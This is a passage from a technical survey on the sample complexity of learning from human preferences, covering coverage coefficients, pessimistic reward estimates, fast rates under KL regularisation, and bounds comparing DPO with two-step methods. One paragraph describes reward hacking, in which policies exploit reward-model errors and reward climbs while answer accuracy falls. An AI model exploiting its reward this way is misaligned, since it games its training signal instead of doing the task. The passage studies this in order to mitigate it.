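The coefficient equals 1 for π_ref and grows as π concentrates on responses that π_ref rarely gives. If a policy puts half its probability on a response that has probability 0.01 under π_ref, that response alone contributes 0.5 × 0.5/0.01 = 25. In the three-response example, the Gibbs policy has a coefficient of 1.7, and the policy that always gives the best response has a coefficient of 5.

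The coefficient converts an error on the data into an error under π. Let e(x,a) be the error r̂ − r*, minus its average under π_ref for the same prompt. Subtracting the average changes nothing in the decomposition, since the two reward terms have opposite signs. Rewriting the expectation and applying Cauchy-Schwarz gives

|E_π[e]| = |E_ref[(π/π_ref)·e]| ≤ √(C^π)·√(E_ref[e²]),

because the average of (π/π_ref)² under π_ref is exactly C^π. For a class of N reward functions, the earlier regression bound implies that E_ref[e²] is at most 2·log(N/δ)/(γ²n). (This is half the bound for reward differences, because a difference contains the errors of two independent responses.) Applying the inequality to both reward terms and dropping the KL term, we get

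J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ (√(C^π) + √(C^π̂))·√(2·log(N/δ)/(γ²n)).

This finite-sample guarantee applies to the ordinary two-step method, with no correction to the reward estimate. Its weakness is that it depends on C^π̂, which is unknown until training ends. A guarantee given in advance has to assume that the data cover every policy the method might return, an assumption called all-policy coverage. Huang and colleagues note that the data requirements of uncorrected methods typically scale with the largest coefficient of any policy in the class.

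The KL penalty limits the size of the coefficient C^π̂. The earlier bound on the Gibbs policy's probability ratios implies that C^π̂ is at most exp(1/β) when the estimated rewards lie between 0 and 1. The number of comparisons needed to reach a given gap grows in proportion to C^π̂.

The coefficient can be enormous in real training runs. It is the average of exp(log(π/π_ref)), which is at least exp(KL(π ‖ π_ref)) by Jensen's inequality. Xiong and colleagues cite PPO runs in which the KL divergence from the starting model exceeded 25. For such a policy, the coefficient is at least e^25, or about 72 billion, so the bound is useless for any dataset that people could label.

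Density ratios are a pessimistic measure of coverage because they treat every response as unrelated to every other. If rewards are linear in known features, coverage depends instead on the multiplier √(zᵀ Σ_D⁻¹ z) from the regression bound, where z is now the difference in average features between two policies. This multiplier can be small even when the policies produce responses that never appear in the data.

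### A dataset that defeats the raw estimate

Zhu and colleagues construct a case in which the dataset covers the best response well but the raw estimate fails at any sample size. It has one prompt, four responses and a linear reward with true weights (−1, 0.1, 0.9).

| Response | Features | True reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 |

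Annotators compare response 1 with response 2 in n − 1 of the n comparisons, and response 2 with response 3 in the remaining one. The n − 1 comparisons determine the second weight accurately. Annotators never compare response 4 with another response, but its advantage over response 3 equals the second weight, so the data cover that advantage well.

The first weight depends only on the single remaining label. Response 2 is worse than response 3 by 1, so it wins with probability σ(−1), or 27%. When it wins, maximum likelihood makes the first weight positive, and responses 1 and 2 appear better than 3 and 4. A policy that picks the highest estimate then loses at least 1 in true reward. Raising n doesn't help, because the extra comparisons all concern the other weight. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the expected plain gap is at least 0.1 for every n above 1. With a 27% chance of losing at least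 1, the expected gap is in fact about 0.27 or more.

Their policy is greedy, with no KL penalty. Adding a penalty makes the failure less severe but does not remove it. Suppose the reference policy is uniform over the four responses, β = 0.5, and the length of the weight vector is at most 2, as in their proof. For large n, the unlucky label pushes the first weight to about 1.36. The resulting Gibbs policy gives responses 1 and 2 about 94% of the time, and its regularised gap is about 0.89. At β = 5 the gap is still 0.14. The gap does not shrink as n grows in either case.

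The example depends on the lopsided choice of pairs. If both responses in a pair always came from the uniform reference policy, responses 2 and 3 would be compared repeatedly, and those comparisons would correct the estimate. For this dataset, the answer to Huang and colleagues' question is that the data contain the information needed to prefer response 4 to response 3, but one noisy label overrides it in the raw estimate.

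### Pessimism

Pessimism means lowering a reward estimate where the data leave it uncertain. In the example, a confidence interval for the first weight is wide enough to include its true value of −1, so the worst plausible reward of response 1 is −0.9 or lower. The worst plausible reward of response 4 approaches 0.1 as n grows. The pessimistic method chooses the response whose worst plausible reward is highest, which is response 4 once n is large enough. Zhu and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the plain gap of this method shrinks like 1/√n.

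Xiong and colleagues extended the method to the KL-regularised objective. Write U for the earlier bound on the weight error, √(Δᵀ(Σ_D + λI)Δ), which is of order √(d/(γ²n)) for a suitable λ. For a feature vector v, let

M(v) = √(vᵀ(Σ_D + λI)⁻¹v).

With probability at least 1 − δ, the bound |Δᵀv| ≤ U·M(v) holds for all v simultaneously. It therefore holds for vectors chosen after looking at the data, including the features of the policy the method returns.

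Comparisons give information only about reward differences, so uncertainty has to be measured relative to some fixed point ν. A natural choice is the average feature vector of π_ref's responses, though Zhu and colleagues suggest the most common feature vector in the data. The theorem covers two ways of using U·M.

*Option I* subtracts one penalty from the whole policy. The output π̂ maximises

E_π[r̂] − U·M(E_π[φ] − ν) − β·E[KL(π ‖ π_ref)],

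and for every comparator π of Gibbs form,

J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ 2U·M(E_π[φ] − ν).

*Option II* subtracts a penalty from each response separately. It replaces r̂(x,a) by r̂(x,a) − U·M(φ(x,a) − ν) and returns the Gibbs policy for that lower reward, which satisfies

J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ 2U·E_π[M(φ(x,a) − ν)] − β·E[KL(π ‖ π̂)].

The proof for Option II uses the decomposition again. Measured relative to ν, the lowered reward never exceeds the true one, so the dangerous second term is at most zero. The first term grows, because the original estimate for a response may already be too low by U·M and the penalty subtracts another U·M. Together these give the factor of 2.

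Neither reward error bound depends on the coverage of π̂. Only the comparator's coverage matters, which is what single-policy coverage means. The guarantee also holds for all comparators simultaneously, so it bounds how far the learned policy can fall short of the best policy that the data cover, even if that policy is unknown.

Option I has the smaller penalty, because it averages the features before measuring uncertainty. Take the earlier dataset with accuracy and politeness, where the multiplier for one unit of politeness was 10. Suppose a policy is one unit more polite than the average response of π_ref half the time and one unit less polite the other half, and otherwise matches it. Its average features equal ν, so Option I charges it nothing. Option II charges it 10·U. (Option II also benefits from a separate ν for each prompt, since comparisons never fix the level of rewards from one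 prompt to the next. The proof works unchanged.)

Only Option I is guaranteed to do no worse than the reference policy. If the comparator is π_ref, its average features equal ν, so the right-hand side is zero and J(π̂) ≥ J(π_ref). Since the KL penalty of π_ref is zero, the true reward of π̂ must exceed that of π_ref by at least β·KL(π̂ ‖ π_ref). This holds with probability at least 1 − δ regardless of coverage, provided that the linear reward and the Bradley-Terry model are correct. Returning π_ref unchanged would also satisfy the guarantee, so it does not ensure any improvement.

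Option II is easier to use with PPO because its penalty applies to each response separately. A developer who could compute the penalty could subtract it from the reward that PPO maximises. The penalty in Option I depends on the policy's average features over all prompts, so PPO cannot use it as a score for a single response.

A rate in n requires an assumption about coverage. Let z̄ be the difference between the average features of π and ν, and suppose that for some c > 0

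vᵀ Σ_D v ≥ c·(vᵀz̄)² for every v.

This condition means that any error in the weights that distorts the comparator's average advantage over π_ref also appears in the compared pairs. Then M(z̄) is at most 1/√c, and Option I has a regularised gap of at most 2U/√c, which is of order √(d/(cγ²n)). This holds even if the data contain no information about any other direction. Xiong and colleagues give a bound on the multiplier that is √d times larger because they sum over d eigenvalues of z̄z̄ᵀ, only one of which is non-zero.

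Zhu and colleagues prove a lower bound on the plain gap. If Λ ≥ 2 is the largest multiplier allowed for the best policy, d exceeds 6 and n is at least of order dΛ², then for every method there is a problem on which the plain gap is at least of order Λ·√(d/n). This matches the pessimistic upper bound apart from constants and the factor γ, so no method can do much better than that bound. The regularised gap can shrink faster than 1/√n, but this requires using the KL term differently.

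### General reward classes

*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) removes the assumption that rewards are linear. Its algorithm keeps every reward function whose log-likelihood on the comparisons is within about log(N/δ) of the maximum. With high probability, the true reward is among them. The algorithm then returns the policy with the largest worst-case advantage over π_ref across these reward functions.

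Write V_r(π) = E_π[r] − E_ref[r] for the advantage of π over π_ref when the reward is r. The proof is a chain of three comparisons:

V_r*(π̂) ≥ min_r V_r(π̂) ≥ min_r V_r(π) ≥ V_r*(π) − (the most that V_r(π) can fall below V_r*(π)).

The first inequality holds because r* is among the survivors, the second because π̂ has the best worst case, and the third by definition. The final quantity concerns the comparator alone. To bound it, Zhan and colleagues define the coefficient

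Q(π) = max over r of [V_r*(π) − V_r(π)] / √(mean squared error of r's reward differences on the data),

or zero if that is negative. With probability at least 1 − δ, the plain gap between π and π̂ is at most a constant times

Q(π)·√(log(N/δ)/(γ²n)).

When the compared responses come independently from π_ref, Q(π) is at most √(C^π), and it can be much smaller if the class is simple. For linear rewards, Q(π) is at most Zhu and colleagues' multiplier, and the theorem then recovers their result up to logarithmic factors. Q(π_ref) is zero, so this algorithm also never does worse than the reference policy. The algorithm has no KL penalty, so both the comparison and the guarantee concern true reward alone.

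Zhan and colleagues also prove that coverage of whole responses is necessary in general. Covering each token well, given the tokens before it, is not enough, because small ratios multiply over a response. If a policy gives each of 100 tokens 1.1 times the probability that the data distribution gives it, the ratio for the whole response is 1.1^100, or about 13,800. They construct problems in which annotators judge complete responses and the data has good coverage at every step, yet the gap of any method stays above a fixed amount, however large n is.

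This generality makes the method harder to compute. Zhan and colleagues state that the final step, a search for the policy with the best worst case, is computationally hard in general. They propose a version that developers could run, which replaces the likelihood constraint with a penalty, but the theorem covers only the exact search.

### What developers can actually run

For single-policy coverage, the linear method needs the penalty U·M, and the general method needs the full set of plausible reward functions. Nobody can compute either faithfully for a large network. Xiong and colleagues call uncertainty estimation for general neural networks "still an open problem", and Huang and colleagues regard it as perhaps the greatest barrier to pessimism in language models.

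The usual substitute is an ensemble. Xiong and colleagues describe a version in which developers train five reward models independently, average their scores for a response, and subtract a multiple of the scores' variance. This considerably reduced over-optimisation with both PPO and best-of-n sampling, which draws several responses and keeps the one with the highest score. *UMM-RM* (2025) still lists ensembles and uncertainty-aware objectives among the main remedies.

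However, disagreement between models is not a confidence bound. If all five models learn to favour long answers, they will agree on a high score for a long, empty answer, and the variance will be low even though the answer is bad. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) tested ensembles on human preference data, including some whose members differed in both pretraining and fine-tuning. The ensembles reduced reward hacking, which is the exploitation of errors in a reward model, but several hacks remained. The paper also raises an objection that applies to the theorems above. A confidence set like that of Zhu and colleagues accounts for having only n comparisons, but it takes the pretrained features as given. If those features cannot separate a helpful answer from one that merely sounds helpful, more careful statistics will not detect the problem.

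A recent experiment points to the same conclusion, though with a different kind of reward. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), language models judged a policy's answers to school mathematics problems, with no reward model trained on comparisons. Using several judges instead of one made the reward curve smoother. In both cases, after an initial improvement, the reward kept rising while the accuracy of the answers fell.

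*Sail into the Headwind* (2024) mentions another approximation, a lightweight uncertainty estimate that treats the reward model as approximately linear and yields a pessimistic reward. This estimate again uses the formula for M, so it also depends on the chosen features.

A standard PPO pipeline uses the maximum-likelihood reward without any of these corrections and adds a KL penalty. Zhu and colleagues suggest that their analysis justifies this penalty, since it keeps the policy near responses that the data cover. Huang and colleagues argue that the penalty is too weak to supply pessimism, and the arithmetic supports them. The KL penalty depends on how often π_ref gives a response, while pessimism depends on how well the comparisons determine its reward. The two often go together when the data come from π_ref, but with other data they can be unrelated. In the four-response example, the reference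 policy is uniform, so the KL penalty is the same for all four responses, although the data determine the advantage of response 4 over response 3 precisely and that of response 1 hardly at all.

The strongest offline guarantee for the two-step method therefore doesn't apply to the pipelines that developers usually run. The weaker theorem, which has C^π̂ in its bound, applies to them instead. Because ordinary PPO on a raw reward estimate has no single-policy guarantee, the lack of one doesn't put DPO at a disadvantage to it. A fair comparison must either leave pessimism out of both methods or add it to both.

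## What does the KL penalty add to the guarantee?

The policy bounds so far shrink like 1/√n, and their proofs barely use the KL penalty. A sharper analysis shows that the regularised gap can shrink like 1/n, so doubling the number of comparisons halves it. The rate is faster because, with the Gibbs policy, a small error in the reward estimate increases the gap by an amount proportional to the square of the error.

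### The gap is quadratic in the reward error

Fix a prompt. By the earlier formula for J, the regularised gap of any policy π̂ is

J(π*) − J(π̂) = β·KL(π̂ ‖ π*).

Now let π̂ be the Gibbs policy for an estimate r̂, and write e = r̂ − r* for the error. Let π_u be the Gibbs policy for the reward r* + u·e. It equals π* at u = 0 and π̂ at u = 1, and in between it is proportional to π*·exp(u·e/β). Therefore

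β·KL(π_u ‖ π*) = u·E_{π_u}[e] − β·log E_π*[exp(u·e/β)].

Differentiate with respect to u. The derivative of the last term cancels E_{π_u}[e], which leaves u times the derivative of E_{π_u}[e]. That derivative is the variance of e under π_u, divided by β. Integrating from 0 to 1 gives the exact formula

J(π*) − J(π̂) = (1/β)·∫₀¹ u·Var_{π_u}(e) du.

When the errors are small compared with β, every π_u is close to π*, and the integral of u is ½, so

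J(π*) − J(π̂) ≈ Var_π*(e)/(2β).

With many prompts, both sides are averages over them. Adding a constant to e does not change the variance, which suits comparisons because they do not determine the reward's absolute level. Zhao and colleagues base their theorem on a slightly different form of this result. Their printed equality omits a factor between 0 and 1, but the upper bound they derive from it is correct.

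For example, the reference policy might give two equally good responses equally often, with β = 1. If the estimate scores the first response 0.2 higher than the second, the learned policy gives the first 55% of the time. The variance of e is 0.01, so the formula gives a predicted gap of 0.005. The table compares the exact gap with the bound from the previous section, which limits the two reward errors separately.

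| Error in the reward difference | Bound on the two reward errors | Exact regularised gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.0050 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.0012 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0003 |

The older bound is too large because the two reward terms in the earlier decomposition partly cancel, but each is bounded separately by the typical size of e. The terms add up to the average of e under π̂ minus its average under π*. If e is small, the two policies nearly agree, so this difference is a product of two small numbers, only one of which appears in the older bound. In the first row the difference is 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01, and the KL term in the decomposition removes half of that.

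The regression theorems bound the mean squared error of the reward by a term of order 1/n. Older proofs take the square root of that bound, which gives a rate of 1/√n, while the new formula uses the bound directly and so gives a rate of 1/n.

Without a penalty, the loss from an error can be about as large as the error, rather than quadratic in it. Suppose the true rewards of two responses differ by 0.1, and an error slightly larger than 0.1 reverses their estimated order. A policy that always picks the higher estimate then switches completely to the worse response and loses 0.1. With the KL penalty, the policy shifts gradually as the estimates change, and a small shift from the maximum of a smooth objective lowers its value very little.

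For larger errors, the gap depends on the variance of the errors under the policies between π* and π̂, not just under π*. In the earlier three-response example with β = 0.5, response A was misjudged by 1. The variance under π* alone predicts a gap of 0.147 in either direction, but the exact gap was 0.236 when the estimate was too high and 0.055 when it was too low. Overrating A moves the policy towards A, where the variance is larger. If the errors span a range w from lowest to highest, their variance is at most w²/4 under any policy, so the gap is at most w²/(8β). The gap is also at most w, which is the tighter bound once w exceeds 8β.

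### Collecting comparisons in rounds

Early guarantees for the KL-regularised objective did not use this fact. Xiong and colleagues analyse an algorithm that collects new comparisons during training. In each round it fits a reward to all comparisons so far and computes the Gibbs policy, which they call the main agent. Annotators then compare responses from this policy with responses from a second policy. Their two online theorems differ in the choice of this second policy.

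In the first theorem (Theorem 2 in the paper), the second policy is a fixed reference policy, usually π_ref. The algorithm has no step for finding unfamiliar responses, so it needs an initial dataset that covers the advantage of π* over π_ref. The bound has one term that shrinks like 1/√m, where m is the number of comparisons per round, and another proportional to the multiplier M for that advantage. M is computed from the initial and new comparisons together. Xiong and colleagues argue informally that as the main policy approaches π*, new comparisons should increasingly concern the difference between π* and π_ref, so M should fall. Their explicit rate does not account for the coverage that new data provide. They also assume that the initial dataset is comparable in size to the new data, which they consider realistic because Llama 2 used 1.5 million initial comparisons and 1.4 million new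 ones.

Theorem 3 needs no initial coverage. Here the second policy maximises its uncertainty relative to the main policy, measured by the multiplier for the difference in their average features. The algorithm considers only policies whose KL divergence from the main policy, multiplied by β, does not exceed a bound based on that uncertainty. With high probability, this set contains π* in every round. After about d·log d rounds of d/(γ²ε²) comparisons each, at least one main policy has a regularised gap of order ε. The total number of comparisons is of order

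d²/(γ²ε²),

up to logarithms. With d = 4,096, rewards between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.1, this is about 43 billion comparisons, spread over some 44,000 rounds. Developers who collect new feedback typically do so about once a week. The theorem also doesn't identify the good round, so the algorithm chooses among the policies with a validation set.

Zhao and colleagues replaced 1/ε² with 1/ε for small ε. Their theorem uses a first batch of order D²/β² and a second of order 1/(βε), both multiplied by exp(B)·log(N/δ). They need two batches because the quadratic formula measures the error under the policies π_u, which nobody can sample from because they depend on the unknown r*. The first batch, drawn from π_ref, is large enough to bring the reward error below β for every response, apart from a shift for each prompt. The Gibbs policy for this first estimate then differs from every π_u by a probability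 ratio of at most exp(4), or about 55. The second batch is drawn from this Gibbs policy, so a small mean squared error on it guarantees a small variance under every π_u.

Coverage affects only the size of the first batch, so it adds to the total number of comparisons instead of multiplying it. If we leave out the common factor and set D² = 100, β = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, each batch needs 10,000 comparisons, for a total of 20,000. Zhao and colleagues also prove a bound under a different assumption, that no policy within a certain KL distance of π_ref gives a response more than C times as often as π_ref does. That bound is of order C/(βε), or 1 million comparisons if C = 100. They compare it with an earlier analysis that requires C²/ε², or 10 billion.

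However, D is demanding because it requires good estimates for every response π_ref can produce. If each prompt-response pair has its own unrelated reward, D² is at least on the order of the inverse probability of the rarest pair, which is enormous for long texts. With linear rewards, D² can be of order d, but only if π_ref samples all the relevant directions well.

For ε below β, the size of the second batch matches their lower bound in its dependence on β, ε and log N, but the factor exp(B) remains unmatched.

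### Optimism and pessimism at the faster rate

An online learner is often judged by its regret, the sum of its policies' gaps over T rounds. If the gap in round t is 1/√t, the regret is about 2√T, which is 2,000 after a million rounds. If the gap is 1/t, the regret is about log T, which is about 14 after the same number of rounds.

Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, achieve a logarithmic regret without assuming coverage. Their algorithm is optimistic: it adds an uncertainty bonus to each reward estimate, so that with high probability no estimate is too low. The error e is then never negative. As u rises from 0 to 1, π_u moves towards responses with larger errors, so the average of e² under π_u can only grow. The quadratic formula therefore gives

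J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ E_π̂[e²]/(2β).

The learner samples its next response from π̂, so it collects data exactly where the bound needs accuracy. The regret is of order

(1/β)·d_R·log(N·T),

where d_R, the eluder dimension, measures how much new responses can surprise a learner that fits all its past data. For linear rewards it is about d, up to a logarithm. In terms of sample size, a gap of ε takes about d_R·log N/(βε) observations.

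These observations are noisy numerical rewards, not comparisons. The paper justifies this by pointing to reasoning models, whose developers can often check whether an answer is correct. It calls an extension to comparisons straightforward but does not work it out.

With a fixed dataset, the same argument runs in the opposite direction. Pessimism makes e at most zero, relative to a suitable level, so the average of e² under π_u is largest at u = 0, and

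J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ E_π*[e²]/(2β).

Only errors on responses that π* gives now matter, which is single-policy coverage with a quadratic error. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, were the first to prove the 1/ε rate under such a condition. Their algorithm needs a number of observations of order

D*²·log N/(βε).

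D*² is based on the ratio of two reward functions' squared difference at a response to their mean squared difference on the data. It is the largest such ratio for any pair of reward functions, averaged over the responses of π*. The paper also proves that every method needs on the order of C*·log N/(βε) observations on some problem, where C* is the largest value of π*(a|x)/π_ref(a|x). The two bounds depend on β and ε in the same way but measure coverage differently. The main analysis assumes observed rewards, and the paper extends it to comparisons under the Bradley-Terry model.

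The same paper shows that some penalties are easier to learn with than the KL divergence. For a penalty of the form E_ref[f(π/π_ref)], where f is convex and its second derivative stays above some α > 0, log N/(αβε) observations are enough without pessimism or a coverage coefficient, and a lower bound of the same order holds. The KL divergence corresponds to f(z) = z·log z, whose second derivative, 1/z, approaches zero as z grows. The penalty therefore curves least for responses that a policy gives far more often than π_ref does, which are also the responses the data cover worst. Changing the penalty also changes the best policy, so the gaps under different penalties are not directly comparable.

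### No bonus and no correction

Developers usually use the reward estimate as it is. Wu and colleagues prove fast rates for this practice, which they call greedy sampling, under both the Bradley-Terry model and general preferences. In their online algorithm, annotators compare a response from the current Gibbs policy with one from π_ref. With rewards between 0 and 1, the regularised regret is at most of order

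exp(1/β)·d_R·log(N·T/δ),

where their proof focuses on the growth in T, and d_R is now the eluder dimension for reward differences.

In an ordinary bandit problem, a greedy learner can fail permanently if an unlucky early label makes a good response look bad and the learner never tries it again. A Gibbs policy cannot abandon a response this way, because it gives every response at least exp(−1/β) times as often as π_ref does, or 14% as often when β = 0.5. The second response in each comparison also comes from π_ref, which adds further variety.

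For a fixed dataset, a short proof combines the quadratic formula with the regression bound. Suppose both responses in every comparison come independently from π_ref. No π_u gives a response more than exp(1/β) times as often as π_ref does, so the variance of e under π_u is at most exp(1/β) times its mean square under π_ref, measured around its average for each prompt. The earlier regression bound limits that mean square to 2·log(N/δ)/(γ²n). Together,

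J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ exp(1/β)·log(N/δ)/(βγ²n).

The uncorrected two-step method therefore achieves the 1/n rate on such a dataset, provided that the reward class contains r* and training reaches the Gibbs policy exactly. Wu and colleagues prove a result of this type, requiring

n ≥ 6·exp(2/β + 1)·C·log(N/δ)/(βε).

Their coefficient C compares the pairs that π_ref would produce with those in the data, and it equals 1 if the two match.

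| β | 1/β | 6·exp(2/β + 1)/β |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 121 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1,781 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 79 billion |

Xiong and colleagues use β = 0.1 in all their experiments. For rewards between 0 and 1, the guarantee at that value is useless in practice, although its rate in n is the best possible. The shorter proof above replaces exp(2/β) with exp(1/β), which is still about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

Wu and colleagues call their condition single-policy coverage because the data need to cover only π_ref. Data that cover π_ref also cover every Gibbs policy, but the coverage of each response can be weaker by a factor of up to exp(1/β). The pessimistic method depends on how well the data cover π* itself. In the three-response example, π* gives no response more than 2.6 times as often as π_ref does, while exp(1/β) is 7.4.

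The theorem also has to be read as applying only to pairs of responses drawn independently. The coefficient C multiplies the separate frequencies of the first and second responses, so it does not depend on which responses were paired. If annotators compare only W with X and Y with Z, in random order, and π_ref is uniform, then C is 1, even though no comparison links the two pairs and the reward difference between W and Y remains unknown.

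In a simulation with six possible responses, Wu and colleagues found that regret grew at a similar rate under greedy and optimistic sampling, but was slightly higher under greedy sampling. They set β = 1, where exp(1/β) is only 2.7, so they could not test whether small values of β cause an exponential loss.

Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, avoid the exponential factor by adding an assumption about coverage. Their preference model is built from d features of each response and allows cyclic preferences. Greedy sampling then has a regret of at most order

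d⁴·(log T)²/(β·c),

up to other logarithms, where c measures how well the available responses cover the features. The result holds for a broad family of penalties. Lee and colleagues conclude that fast rates come from strong convexity, meaning a guaranteed minimum amount of curvature in the penalty, and are not special to KL.

### When the penalty is too weak

The lower bound of Zhao and colleagues already implied that the fast rate cannot last as β approaches zero. Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, locate the change for problems with S prompts and A possible responses to each. They analyse a simple pessimistic algorithm that averages the observed rewards of each response and subtracts a penalty proportional to one over the square root of the number of observations. With K = S·A·C*, the regularised gap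 is, up to logarithms, at most the smaller of

K/(βn) and √(K/n).

Proven lower bounds match the guarantee in both cases, so no method can do substantially better across such problems. The two expressions are equal when both equal β, so the fast rate begins once the gap has fallen to about β.

The next table sets K = 1,000 and ignores constants and logarithms.

| Observations n | Gap at β = 0.1 | Gap at β = 0.01 |
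| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 100,000 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.010 | 0.032 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.0010 | 0.010 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

Up to 100,000 observations, the penalty does not change the rate. A Gibbs policy with a very small β almost always chooses the response with the highest estimated reward, so errors in the estimates change its output nearly as abruptly as they would with no penalty.

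The online problem has the same transition. For a single prompt with K responses, Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, prove an upper bound on regret of order K·(log T)²/β and a lower bound of order K·log T/β when β is at least √(K/T). For smaller β, both bounds are of order √(KT), up to logarithmic factors, as they are without a penalty. The transition also occurs with forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π), which averages over the responses of π_ref instead of those of π. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability*, prove the first 1/ε bounds for that penalty and show that the slow rate returns when the penalty is weak.

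Both papers by Ji and co-authors assume that the learner observes a noisy reward for each response. Comparisons give less information, and existing bounds for them include an extra factor such as exp(B) or 1/γ². Nobody has proved equally tight bounds for comparisons across the whole range of β.

### Faster progress towards a different target

The 1/n rate applies to the regularised gap, and true reward alone does not improve as quickly. Suppose two responses have rewards 1 and 0, the reference policy is uniform and β = 1. The Gibbs policy gives the better response 73.1% of the time. If the estimated reward difference is 0.9 instead of 1, this falls to 71.1%. True reward falls by 0.020, but the regularised gap is only 0.0010 because a lower KL penalty offsets most of that loss. Halving the error to 0.05 halves the loss in true reward to 0.010 and quarters the regularised gap to 0.00025. The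 1/√n rate that Pinsker's inequality gave for the plain gap from the Gibbs policy is therefore not just a weakness of the proof.

More data also cannot remove the 27% of cases in which the Gibbs policy itself gives the worse response. Only a smaller β can do that. For any comparator π, the definition of J implies that the shortfall of π̂ in true reward is at most

(regularised gap of π̂) + β·KL(π ‖ π_ref).

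Setting β = ε/KL(π ‖ π_ref) brings both terms down to ε. A sample size proportional to 1/(βε) is then proportional to KL(π ‖ π_ref)/ε², which is the slow rate again. This agrees with the known lower bound of order 1/ε² for maximising reward alone. The fast rate does not make the highest-reward policy easier to find, but it helps a developer who wants the Gibbs policy at a fixed β, for example to preserve the variety of the model's responses.

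The fast rate also requires more precise training. Suppose a policy falls short of the maximum of the estimated objective by τ, and let g = w²/(8β) be the earlier bound on the gap of the exact Gibbs policy. Pinsker's inequality then gives a total regularised gap of at most

(√g + √τ)².

More comparisons reduce g but leave τ unchanged. If τ is 0.01, the bound never falls below 0.01. The bound keeps its 1/n rate only if τ also shrinks like 1/n. The fast-rate theorems set τ to zero.

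One can sample from the exact Gibbs policy without training by drawing a response a from π_ref, accepting it with probability exp((r̂(a) − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest estimated reward for the prompt, and repeating until a response is accepted. Xiong and colleagues point out that this can take many draws. If a typical response scores 1 below the best and β = 0.1, only about one draw in 22,000 is accepted. They propose reaching the target through a sequence of policies with gradually decreasing β. With eleven stages, about 40% of draws would be accepted at each stage. However, this reduces the total number of draws only if a model can sample directly from the previous stage's policy, and training that model brings back the error that exact sampling was meant to avoid.

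## Which method needs fewer comparisons when its assumptions hold?

Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* that, with unlimited comparisons, DPO does as well as the two-step method, which fits a separate reward model, if the reward class contains r* and the policy class contains π*. The two-step method recovers r* exactly and then finds π*, while the DPO loss is smallest at π*.

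### When the two methods return the same policy

The methods can also agree on a finite dataset. By the earlier formula for J, any policy is the exact maximiser of the KL-regularised objective for its own implicit reward. Both methods therefore return the Gibbs policy of a reward estimate that minimises the loss L, and they can differ only in the class of functions they search. If the reward class consists of exactly the implicit rewards of the available policies, apart from shifts f(x), the two minimisations are the same problem. Shi and colleagues prove that the methods agree for unlimited data, and credit Swamy and co-authors with an earlier version of the result. The argument given by Shi and colleagues also works for a finite dataset if training is exact and the minimiser is unique.

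Suppose annotators compare two responses to one prompt 100 times and prefer the first 73 times. The two-step method estimates a reward difference of log(73/27), or 0.99. With β = 0.5 and a uniform reference policy, the Gibbs policy then gives the first response 88% of the time. DPO fits a policy whose implicit reward difference, 0.5·log(π(first)/π(second)), equals 0.99, and this policy also gives the first response 88% of the time.

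One method can therefore need fewer comparisons only if the classes differ or one method uses extra knowledge, such as a penalty that favours simple rewards.

### Bounds for linear rewards and log-linear policies

Nika and colleagues derived the first explicit comparison of the two methods' finite-sample bounds. In their setting, rewards lie between 0 and 1 and are linear in d_R features φ(x,a). Policies are log-linear, which means that

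π_θ(a|x) is proportional to exp(θᵀψ(x,a)),

where ψ(x,a) holds d_P features. Feature vectors have length at most 1, the reward weights have length at most F, and the policy weights have length at most B. The preferences follow Bradley-Terry, and both methods minimise their losses exactly.

The plain gap, measured from the highest reward any policy could reach, is the sum of the regularised gap and a remainder D, which reflects the choice of β. For the exact Gibbs policy in the three-response example, D is 0.325.

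For the two-step method, they assume that r* is linear in the reward features and that the optimal regularised policy is log-linear. They state that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

plain gap = D + Θ(Λ_R·√((d_R + log(6/δ))/(γ²n) + λF²)).

Θ means the expression is both an upper and a lower bound, up to constants. Λ_R is the reward covering number introduced earlier, and γ is the smallest slope of the logistic curve, here for a reward difference of 2F.

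For DPO, they also require the reference policy to be log-linear and the policy features to be rich enough to express every linear reward. If n is at least of order tr(Σ_P⁻¹)/(βB²), where Σ_P is the covariance matrix of the policy features' differences, then with probability at least 1 − δ

plain gap = D + Θ(Λ_P·(d_P + 1)/(βn) + βλΛ_P·B²).

Λ_P is the covering number for the policy features. If we ignore D, λ, the covering numbers and the constants, we are comparing √(d_R/n) with d_P/(βn). When both dimensions are 100 and β = 0.1, the two expressions are as follows.

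| Comparisons n | Two-step, √(d_R/n) | DPO, d_P/(βn) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 100,000 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Nika and colleagues conclude that the two-step method does better with few comparisons and DPO does better with many. They say the switch happens at roughly n = d, but according to the formulas it happens at n = d/β², which is 100 times larger here.

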